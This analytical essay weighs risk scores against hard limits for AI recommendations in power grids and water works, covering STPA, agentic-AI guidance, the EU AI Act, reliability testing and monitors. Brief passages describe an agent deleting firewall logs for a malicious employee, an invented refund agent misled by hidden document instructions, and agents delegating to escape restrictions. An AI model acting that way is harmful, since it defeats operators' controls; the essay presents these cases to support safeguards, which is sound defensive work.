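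Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. For every control action, they look for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about and set constraints to prevent it.

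The third step uses four standard categories. Applied to the recommended switching, they might give the following results:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The line stays overloaded because operators distrust the tool |
| Someone takes a harmful action | The switching leaves relays unable to detect a fault |
| The timing or order is wrong | Operators switch before a line under maintenance is back in service |
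| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The connection stays open after the evening load has changed the flows |

A risk score for the recommendation would normally cover only the error in the second row. STPA finds more ways for things to go wrong, but it doesn't assign them probabilities, so it doesn't rank them by importance. A company that finds forty problems and can afford to fix only ten this year still has to judge which ones matter most.

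### Google's data-centre cooling

A well-known industrial example of AI working inside hard limits is Google's system for cooling its data centres. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. At first, the system made recommendations and staff carried them out. In 2018, Google announced that the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres while their operators supervised.

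Every five minutes, Google's AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best settings that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions against a second set of constraints before carrying them out. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the energy savings. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the plant could fall back on conventional rules. Google reported that average savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

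The system also scored possible actions by estimating its confidence in each one, and it discarded those with low confidence. The limits were meant for cases where that estimate was wrong. Google's announcement reported the energy savings but not how often the local checks rejected an instruction. It therefore shows that AI can save energy within hard limits, but gives little evidence of how much harm the limits prevented.

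DeepMind later tested a similar approach outside Google with the cooling manufacturer Trane. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. Jim Gao, who had worked on the Google system, co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial plants and data centres.

Hard limits work well for cooling because a server hall usually takes minutes to overheat, which gives a fallback time to take over, and because a temperature setting can be changed back. A power grid is a harder case, since a cascade can spread across it in seconds.

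### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners relies more on limits than on scores. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Where an AI system updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person has to step in.

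Another recommendation is to send data out of the operational network to the AI system without giving the system permanent access back in. An attacker who takes over an AI system with no path into the network can still make it give bad advice but can't use it to open a breaker.

The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies do not propose values for any of these limits. They note that each sector has its own safe states and procedures, that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

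The advice is stricter for AI agents, which can take a series of actions by themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access to critical systems. The guidance covers IT environments, but an operator who followed it in a control room probably could not let an agent open breakers on a transmission grid.

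Many of its recommendations describe hard limits in software:

- Agents work under constraints that they cannot override, and they cannot change their own privileges.
- The system checks an agent's permission at every request, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date.
- An agent gets more access in phases and loses it again after failures.
- In uncertain situations, the agent stops and passes the matter to a person.
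- Designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in this.

A scenario in the guidance shows why permissions can matter more than accuracy. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Better patching would not have prevented this, but withholding write access to the logs would have.

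The agencies still recommend some scoring. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which amounts to a risk matrix with a third scale. They also recommend STPA, because the risks of agents often come from interactions between components. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies would put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

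### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for high-risk systems combine scoring with limits. For example, providers must estimate the system's risks and make it possible for a person to stop the system safely.

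These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed them for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling units of the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A water company could therefore install an exempt tool in 2029.

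The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble adds that a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, user assistance or automation.

It isn't clear whether a tool that recommends switching to save congestion costs is a safety component. Its purpose is optimisation, so it has no safety function, but a wrong switching action could black out a hospital. The European Commission's draft guidelines can be used to argue either way. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that they treat software for efficient combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, because a failure could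 cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. However, that example comes from the rules on products. For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes a "narrow gateway" of several conditions that must all hold, including that the system is intended for use as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Software that optimises the cooling in the same building would be harder to classify.

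According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, so a provider can't avoid the duties by keeping a person in charge. Linked agents would also be assessed as one system, so that a company can't escape the rules by splitting a dangerous function into harmless-looking parts. The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026.

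### R-BED and reversibility

Srivastava's R-BED framework is meant to organise the evidence for such decisions without an overall risk score. It sorts the evidence into 13 areas covering technical failures, controls and consequences. Users may not score, weight or multiply these areas, because good results in one shouldn't make up for missing evidence in another. For example, a switching tool might do very well on past cases, but that wouldn't show whether a breaker's interlock works. R-BED still uses probabilities for individual questions, such as how often a safeguard fails.

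The framework assigns each of an agent's actions to one of four reversibility classes, and the organisation chooses the class from which a human has to approve the action. Srivastava's worked example is a customer-service agent that pays refunds, so the infrastructure examples in this table are only illustrations:

| Class | Meaning | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | No external effect | A tool ranks switching options on a planner's screen |
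| R1 | Automatically reversible | Software restores the old voltage setting if readings drift |
| R2 | Reversible only with effort or compensation | An operator cuts off a factory and pays for the lost production |
| R3 | Irreversible | A treatment plant releases sewage into a river |

Reversibility is often easier to judge than probability, but it can change with the situation. Opening a connection in a substation looks like R1 on a quiet day. If the breaker may be unable to close again, the action is at least R2. If the relays can't detect a fault that could destroy a transformer, the action could be R3. Someone has to predict which of these situations the grid is in before choosing the class.

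R-BED classifies a possible harm as high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, even if a safeguard is in place. This avoids the weakness of the banking scheme, where human approval could move a dangerous agent into the tier with the lightest tests. For every high-consequence harm, the organisation has to work through at least one severe scenario without assigning it a probability. A grid company might ask whether it could restore power if the AI system, its monitoring and the telephone network all failed in the same storm. Until the organisation has done this, whether it could withstand the loss counts as unresolved, and R-BED does not allow full deployment while any such question is open.

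A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works. In the invented refund example, hidden instructions in a document led the agent to attempt an excessive refund in 3 of 20 tests. The developers added a check on the company's server rather than making the agent harder to deceive, and the check blocked all 60 forced attempts. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, so Srivastava would allow only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests. The pilot also depends on the server checks, because handling fewer requests does not prevent a harmful one.

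Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about how well R-BED works and proposes studies to test them, but none has taken place. One hypothesis is that the rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that they support. This hypothesis may be the most important one for an infrastructure operator, because blocking a good action can also cause harm.

### The probabilities inside a limit

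The first objection to limiting actions is that limits also depend on probabilities. The N-1 rule covers single failures and leaves out most combinations because engineers consider them too unlikely to justify the cost of guarding against them. Functional safety standards state the probabilities explicitly. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety systems by how often they fail when needed, and a system at the second of its four levels may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands.

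Such a figure is only reassuring if the safety system rarely has to act. Suppose the float switch at the water works fails once in 100 demands. If the tank gets too full once a year, it should overflow about once a century. An AI system that saves energy by keeping the tank nearly full might make the switch part of normal operation, triggering it every week. The tank would then overflow about once every two years, even though the switch is as reliable as before.

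Defenders of limits can accept all this and still prefer them. The probabilities behind a limit concern switches and relays, which often have long failure records, while an AI system may be only a few months old. Engineers can also set a limit once, with time for tests and outside review, but someone has to score a recommendation within minutes. These are good reasons to trust the numbers behind a limit more than those behind a score.

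An operator can tell that a limit reduces harm without knowing how often the AI is wrong, but needs a rough error rate to decide how strict the limit should be, because a limit also blocks good recommendations. Suppose the spare-capacity rule blocks some switching actions, each blocked action costs €200,000 for the generator change, and the remaining recommendations are as likely to be wrong as before. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the rule is worth having as long as it blocks fewer than about 68% of actions. If the AI is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the rule costs more than it saves once it blocks about 5.5% of actions.

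### Blocking an urgent action

A grid in trouble may already fail the N-1 check. Suppose any of five single outages would overload a line, and the AI recommends a switching action that reduces that number to one. A rule against any action that leaves the grid failing the check would block this improvement.

The obvious fix is to compare the result with the present situation and allow any action that improves it. This is easy when the action only removes dangers. But if it removes five small overloads and creates one large one, someone has to decide which is worse by weighing probabilities and losses, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

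An AI agent that is uncertain cannot always safely stop and ask a person. Stopping is reasonable for an agent that processes invoices, and a train can usually stop too. But a power grid has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off is the harm that operators are trying to prevent.

Operators can prepare for emergencies by defining a second set of limits. Many lines can carry more than their normal rating for a short time, so an emergency limit could, for example, allow an overload for 15 minutes. A named person, never the AI system, would decide when the emergency limits apply, and the permission would expire automatically. These limits handle the emergencies that planners foresaw, but they also create a way around the normal limits that staff under pressure may use too readily. Staff at E.ON were also in a hurry in 2006 when they skipped the calculation that could have warned them.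 When every available option breaks a limit, the operator has to compare the options, and estimated losses are more useful for that than another rule.

### Permitted steps that combine into harm

An AI system can also cause harm without breaking a limit. Suppose the water works limits each recommendation to one hour of pumping. At the low demand of 30 cubic metres an hour, one such recommendation can raise the tank from 800 to 880 cubic metres, which is safe, but two in a row can raise it to 960. On a grid, two switching actions may each pass the N-1 check when tested separately but fail it together. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may chain tools in unexpected sequences and turn minor errors into major problems.

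Both cases call for limits on the state of the system as well as on the size of each step. The float switch acts at 930 cubic metres, however many recommendations it took to reach that level. The N-1 check catches the second switching action if the software runs the check on the grid as it is after the first. For agents, Srivastava proposes evaluating the whole sequence of actions and preventing an agent from passing on more authority than it has. Otherwise, an agent could get around a restriction by delegating the action to another agent.

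Limiting the state is harder when no sensor measures the danger. For example, a maintenance tool might be allowed to postpone any pump's service by one month. If all 20 pumps at a water works look healthy, the tool could postpone service for all of them. Each decision would be within the limit, but the site would enter winter with no recently serviced pump, and a cold spell that would have disabled one or two could now disable many. A cap on the number of postponed services would prevent this, but someone has to foresee the need for it.

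## Can the probability of a wrong recommendation be known?

All four approaches depend to some degree on how often the AI system is wrong, though hard limits need only a rough figure. People who favour calculation argue that a rough estimate is better than none. Critics reply that an estimate has no basis when the decision is novel, meaning that the available data and tests do not represent the conditions in which the operator must act.

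*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against its 1986 launch, and the shuttle broke apart. The paper argues that risk managers often have to draw imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is just one of the options.

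The same is true of the grid operator. With the other numbers in the running example unchanged, switching is cheaper than changing generator output only if the failure probability is below 2.67% (€200,000 ÷ (0.3 × €24.95 million)). An operator who declines to estimate the probability and pays the €200,000 makes the same choice as one who believes it is above 2.67%.

Choosing whether to act on a recommendation implies an estimate of the probability that it is wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone knows the probability. If the evidence fits 0.2% as well as it fits 20%, writing down 2% doesn't help the operator determine which option is better, and the figure may discourage people from looking for more evidence.

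### How many error-free tests are enough

Suppose engineers give the tool n situations and check each recommendation. If the tool is wrong with probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The engineers then find the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance. Any higher value would make the record even less likely, so they can exclude it with 95% confidence. For any confidence level c, they solve (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − c, which gives the upper limit:

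p = 1 − (1 − c)<sup>1/n</sup>

| Failure probability to exclude | Error-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2.67% (break-even in the example) | 111 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Srivastava gives the same counts for 10%, 1% and 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many trials.

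A company could probably run 111 trials, but the tool passes only if it makes no errors in them. The example assumes the tool is wrong 2% of the time, so it has only an 11% chance of passing, even though switching would be the right choice. A single error raises the requirement to 176 trials. If errors continue at a rate of 2%, it takes about 1,650 trials to rule out an error rate of 2.67% or higher, which is more than 16 years of real decisions at 100 a year. Srivastava requires engineers to set the limit before they test, so that they cannot pick one that the results happen to meet.

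An operator who minimises expected loss can act on less evidence, because that rule uses the average of the plausible failure probabilities rather than the highest. If the operator starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the average after n error-free trials is 1/(n + 2). It falls below 2.67% after 36 such trials. A fair objection is that the starting assumption is arbitrary and still affects the result after so few trials.

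### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out how much testing the most critical software would need in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their examples include software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. If the software is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, it should run for an average of at least 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

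Another approach is to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

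Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argue, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

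A tool that is wrong 2% of the time is far from these extremes. A switching tool might also benefit from an exception Butler and Finelli describe for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the one-in-a-billion target falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. They warn that these figures are optimistic. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone also has to check each answer. For a switching recommendation, the check may take much longer than producing the answer.

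Cascades pose the same problem. In the running example, a recommendation has a 6 in 100,000 chance of starting one. Ruling out a higher chance would take about 50,000 trials without a cascade, which is 500 years of real decisions at 100 a year, or about five weeks on a simulator that needs a minute per trial. The simulated trials would be evidence only about the kinds of cascade that the simulator can produce.

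Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers need numerical estimates of software reliability to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that they can obtain them in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. He therefore expects standards not to require them explicitly, so a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce a risk it could have measured. The same division between measurable and unmeasurable risks makes sense for AI recommendations, since a company can count common errors that engineers are able to check but can't count cascading failures that have never happened.

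### When the tests do not represent the decision

The formula for error-free trials assumes that the trials took place under the same conditions as the decision. The tool in the earlier example was wrong in 5 of 950 cases on ordinary days and 15 of 50 on unusual days. If the share of recommendations made on unusual days rises from 5% to more than about 7.3%, the tool's average error rate rises from 2% to more than 2.67%, even though its error rate on each kind of day stays the same. Always switching then costs more than never switching.

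Identifying the type of day helps more than measuring the average more precisely. The expected loss of switching is about €39,000 on an ordinary day and about €2.2 million on an unusual one, so the operator should accept the recommendation on ordinary days and refuse it on unusual ones. But this requires a separate error rate for each type of day, and Butler and Finelli point out that a failure probability that changes over time takes even more testing than a constant one.

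An update to the AI model can also make old tests irrelevant. At 100 decisions a year, collecting 111 outcomes takes more than 13 months, and the developers may have replaced the model several times by then. Under R-BED, evidence lapses when a component it depends on changes substantially. Engineers can quickly rerun old test cases on the new version, but if the developers used those cases to correct the model, a perfect score may show only that the model has learned them.

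Even without any change, someone has to choose which past cases to compare the decision with. Suppose the tool recommends a switching action on an unusual day, at a substation where a nearby line is under maintenance. The recommendation belongs to all four groups in this invented record:

| Comparison cases | Trials | Errors | Error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
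| All recommendations | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Unusual days | 50 | 15 | 30% | 42% |
| Same substation | 12 | 0 | 0% | 22% |
| Same substation, nearby line under maintenance | 0 | 0 | unknown | 100% |

A narrower group resembles the decision more closely but contains fewer cases. Statistics can't determine which group is right, because that depends on which differences affect the tool's errors. An engineer may know whether maintenance on the nearby line changes the power flows completely or not at all. The company should define the groups before it sees the results, since otherwise a supporter of the tool can choose the group that gives 0% and an opponent the group that gives 30%.

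The critics' objection is strongest for the last row, which contains no data, so any estimate has to come from physical reasoning or from a judgement that another row is similar enough. Supporters of calculation can reply that the operator cannot choose without such a judgement, and that writing it down lets colleagues challenge it.

### Rejected recommendations have no outcome

When an operator rejects a recommended switching action and changes generator output instead, nobody sees what the switching would have done, so the company's records contain outcomes only for recommendations that looked acceptable to a reviewer.

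Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers reject 40, of which 14 are wrong and 26 are right. Operators carry out the other 960, of which 6 are wrong, so the estimated error rate based on outcomes is 0.6%. If the company instead counts every rejected recommendation as wrong, the estimate is 4.6%. The break-even value of 2.67% lies between the two, so the company can't determine from these records whether switching is worthwhile.

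One remedy is to have engineers examine a random sample of the rejected recommendations without knowing what the reviewer decided. They can also run the rejected actions in a simulator, although this won't reveal an error the simulator shares with the tool. Carrying out a random selection of rejected actions would give the best evidence, but an operator could justify that only where a mistake would do little damage.

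Some outcomes are missing from the record even when operators carry out the action. A switching action that leaves the protective relays unable to detect a fault looks like a success until the next fault occurs. If operators reverse the switching before then, the error never appears in the record.

### The AI system's own confidence

An AI system may attach a confidence level to each recommendation. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 98% of the recommendations to which it gives 98% confidence are right. Well-calibrated confidence would be very useful for a novel decision, because the operator could estimate the probability that the recommendation is wrong without a group of similar past cases.

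A tool can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. If the tool in the earlier example gives 98% confidence to all 1,000 recommendations, it is perfectly calibrated overall, because 20 of them are wrong. But on unusual days it is right only 70% of the time. A company therefore has to check calibration separately for unfamiliar conditions, where it has the fewest cases. If the test set includes only five such cases, a tool that gets 30% of them wrong on average has a 17% chance of getting all five right.

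In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's probability estimates, but for forecasts about cyberattacks, not for its own answers. They had the model play five cybersecurity experts and estimate how much AI would help attackers. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks the attackers' AI could solve, and closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two different sets of test tasks for similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

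These tests show that the model was consistent and agreed with some experts, but they don't compare its probabilities with how often the events happened. Consistency alone doesn't make the probabilities accurate, since a tool that always states 98% is also consistent. Before using an AI system's confidence to approve a switching action, a grid company would need to compare that confidence with the share of recommendations that turned out to be right, especially in storms and unusual grid layouts.

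### Combining expert estimates by simulation

Murray and colleagues, who work at the organisation SaferAI, developed their method for risks with little data. It has experts estimate the missing quantities in a structured way:

1. Analysts break a scenario into steps and collect any historical rates that apply.
2. For each quantity, every expert separately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.
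3. The experts discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates separately.
4. A program fits a probability distribution to each expert's estimates. It draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the resulting risk and repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.

The result is a range of possible risks that shows how uncertain the experts are, but the decision can still depend on how the program combines their views. Suppose three grid experts put the probability of a wrong recommendation at 1%, 2% and 6%. The median, 2%, favours switching. The average, 3%, gives an expected loss of about €225,000 and favours the generator change. Murray and colleagues sample each expert equally often, so their method would in effect use the average. The company might learn more by asking why the third expert's estimate is so much higher.

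So far, the researchers have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks that use AI. In one check, they sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he disputed all three. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one person. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so a grid company could use the method to assess a tool in advance but not to judge a recommendation within minutes.

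The method's weaknesses matter most for novel decisions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they tend to choose scenarios that were common in the past. They also expect to underestimate the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the losses, because their ranges cover uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. Comparing independent estimates can increase confidence in the method, but all the estimates may still be wrong.

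### Updating the estimate during operation

Risk estimates made before deployment gradually go out of date. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that continually estimates risk from an AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts how the system will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and infers whether any risk is likely to come from the data, the hardware or the model. It then updates its own model and can change the system's configuration, for example by disconnecting a data source.

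Their example is an invented assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. It usually answers cautiously, but now it confidently states that two drugs need no special monitoring. CENTRY had given an answer this unusual a 4% chance. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.04) = 3.2, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.5. The monitor gives the data a risk rating of 0.977 and the hardware and model much lower ratings. It then disconnects a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer with high confidence.

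The 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable representing data risk is above zero, not the probability that the answer is wrong, and the example assumes the values used to calculate it. Banerjee and Raju also stress that surprise doesn't measure danger, because an unexpected answer may be harmless and an expected one risky. For example, a switching action on a grid might cause no surprise because it looks routine, even though it disables the relays' fault detection.

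CENTRY has many mathematical guarantees, but each depends on assumptions, such as accurate calibration, that a company would have to verify for its own system. Banerjee and Raju say they have not yet tested it experimentally. To do so, they propose degrading one component at a time, for example by supplying poor data, and checking whether that component's rating rises while the others stay stable. A grid company could run this test in a simulator.

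Other monitors have the narrower purpose of detecting harmful changes in conditions. Banerjee and Raju describe one, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, that combines many machine-generated labels with a few verified ones while limiting the chance of false alarms. This method may be more practical for a control room, where engineers can thoroughly check only a few recommendations. The company would learn from an alarm that the old error rate no longer holds, but not whether the next recommendation is wrong.

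### Errors in the risk analysis itself

Even a careful estimate may come from a flawed analysis. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that much of the uncertainty in safety claims comes from limited knowledge, so expert judgement will remain important. Suppose an expert is 95% confident that a tool's failure probability is at most 1%, and makes no claim about the remaining 5%. In the worst case, the tool is always wrong if the expert is mistaken. The overall failure probability could then be as high as 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%, with 5 percentage points of that coming from the expert's doubt.

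Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to catastrophes. They point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, then the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

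Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors is probably higher. One of their examples is a particle collider safety analysis that put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion a year. Even if each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk.

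*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same objection to a physicist's statement that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than 10<sup>−40</sup>.

The argument has less effect on moderately high probabilities, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analysis behind the grid operator's 2% estimate is flawed, and that the failure probability is 10% if it is. The corrected figure is then 2.4%, and switching is still the cheaper option. A flawed analysis could also have overestimated the failure probability, whereas an estimate close to zero can be only slightly too high.

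The cascade is different because its reported probability is only 6 in 100,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cascade analysis is flawed, and that if it is, switching has a 1% chance of starting a cascade. The corrected probability is about 16 in 100,000, which raises the expected loss of switching from €149,700 to about €350,000. The operator should then change generator output instead of switching.

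But the same correction may apply to the alternative, because the example's assumption that changing generator output carries no risk could also be wrong. If that assumption had the same 1% chance of being flawed, with the same 1% chance of a cascade, the expected cost of the generator change would rise to €400,000 and switching would be cheaper again. The correction therefore favours the generator change only if the operator has a better reason to trust its safety, which could be decades of experience with such changes when nobody has tried the switching action before.

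Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. The theory of power flow is well established, so a grid company should probably worry more about a wrong breaker position in the model or a bug in the code. A second team can find some of these errors by repeating the calculation with separate software and data. Another team can try to prove that the action is dangerous. The company can also check the analysis against smaller, more common events. At 100 decisions a year, the running example predicts about six local outages in ten years. If 20 occur, something in the analysis is wrong, and the company should stop trusting its figure for cascades too.

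### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A grid company could test whether estimates for novel decisions are accurate by recording them before the outcome is known. For each recommendation, it would write down the AI system's confidence, an expert's estimate and the system's average error rate. Engineers who hadn't seen these figures would later determine whether the accepted recommendations, and a random sample of those that reviewers rejected, were right. The company would also have to define in advance which conditions count as unfamiliar.

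It could then score each source by the average squared difference between its forecast and the result, counting a wrong recommendation as 1 and a correct one as 0, so lower scores are better. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, a source that always forecasts 2% scores 0.0196, while one that forecasts 0.5% on ordinary days and 30% on unusual days scores 0.0155. Both are calibrated on average, but only the second helps the operator decide when to refuse a recommendation.

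If estimates from experts or the AI system predicted errors in unfamiliar conditions clearly better than the average error rate did, critics would find it hard to maintain that such estimates have no basis for ordinary errors. If the estimates did no better, operators would have little reason to approve a novel action because its estimated probability of error was low. The test would take time because unfamiliar conditions are rare, but grid companies could pool their records if they agreed on what counts as an error.

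No company could settle the question for cascades this way, because it would need tens of thousands of decisions. The best available evidence would be indirect. Independent teams could use different simulators to predict how often smaller failures spread, then compare those predictions with real outages. Accurate predictions would justify more trust in the simulators, but relying on them for a €2 billion blackout would still mean assuming that large cascades develop the same way as small ones.

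## Can the consequences be calculated before acting?

To score the risk of an AI recommendation, an operator needs to know what a wrong action would do as well as how often the tool is wrong. Supporters of calculation point out that power, water and rail systems obey known physical laws, so software can simulate an action before anyone carries it out. Critics accept the physics but argue that disasters tend to involve something the model leaves out, such as a relay whose real setting differs from the one on file.

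### Simulating a switching action

A grid simulation solves the power-flow equations. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this equation for every node i, a point where lines meet:

P<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> × Σ<sub>j</sub> V<sub>j</sub> × (G<sub>ij</sub> cos θ<sub>ij</sub> + B<sub>ij</sub> sin θ<sub>ij</sub>)

P<sub>i</sub> is generation minus demand at the node, and V is voltage. θ<sub>ij</sub> is the angle by which the alternating voltage at i runs ahead of the voltage at j, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the connection between them. A second equation covers reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but raises or lowers the voltage. The software starts with estimates of the voltages and angles, calculates the flows they would cause, and corrects the estimates until the power balances at every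 node.

To simulate the switching in the running example, an engineer would:

1. Estimate the present state of the grid from measurements, including demand, generation and breaker positions.
2. Change the model as the recommendation would change the grid. Opening the connection turns one node into two.
3. Solve the equations for the altered network.
4. Compare every line flow and voltage with its limit.
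5. Remove one important element, solve again, and repeat this for each of the others (the N-1 check).
6. Look for a cascade by disconnecting whatever the protective relays would disconnect, solving again, and continuing until nothing more fails.

Suppose 900 MW flows to a city over three identical lines, each with a limit of 500 MW. Each line carries 300 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, so the grid passes the N-1 check. But if someone has set the relay on one of those two to 440 MW, that line disconnects too. The last line would then have to carry 900 MW, so its relay also disconnects it and the city loses power. The power-flow calculation was correct, but it missed the blackout because of one wrong relay setting.

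### AI systems that test or predict the result

Fuxjäger and colleagues built an assistant that combines an AI search with this kind of simulation. When it predicts that a line will exceed its limit, it searches for remedies and ranks them. The operator can test each one in a load-flow simulation, and the assistant also takes the N-1 check into account. It produces recommendations in less than three seconds, which is fast enough for single actions.

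They also tested the underlying agent on about 245 simulated days with congestion. Changing generator output alone left 0.68% of the original congestion, and switching alone left 5.2%. Combining the two left 0.39% and needed about a fifth as much change in generator output as changing output alone. An operator may therefore do better with some of each, although the running example treats them as alternatives.

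Simulating every possible action takes much longer on a large grid. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) therefore trained a neural network on simulator results to predict how heavily loaded the worst line would be after an action. Their system acts only when a line is already close to its limit. It shortlists the actions with the lowest predicted loading, and a second network chooses among them.

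They tested the system on five simulated weeks for each of three grids:

| Substations | Possible actions | Shortlist | Average time the grid kept running | Time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 209 | 64 | 7 days (the maximum) | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 36 | 66,978 | 512 | 6.2 days | 0.9 milliseconds |
| 118 | 73,357 | 512 | 1.5 days | 32 milliseconds |

On the 36-substation grid, the system was about 200 times faster than a method that simulated every action, and it earned 94.6% as much reward. The largest grid was much harder, partly because a simulated opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once. A specialised program kept that grid running for an average of 2.5 days, but took 81 milliseconds per decision.

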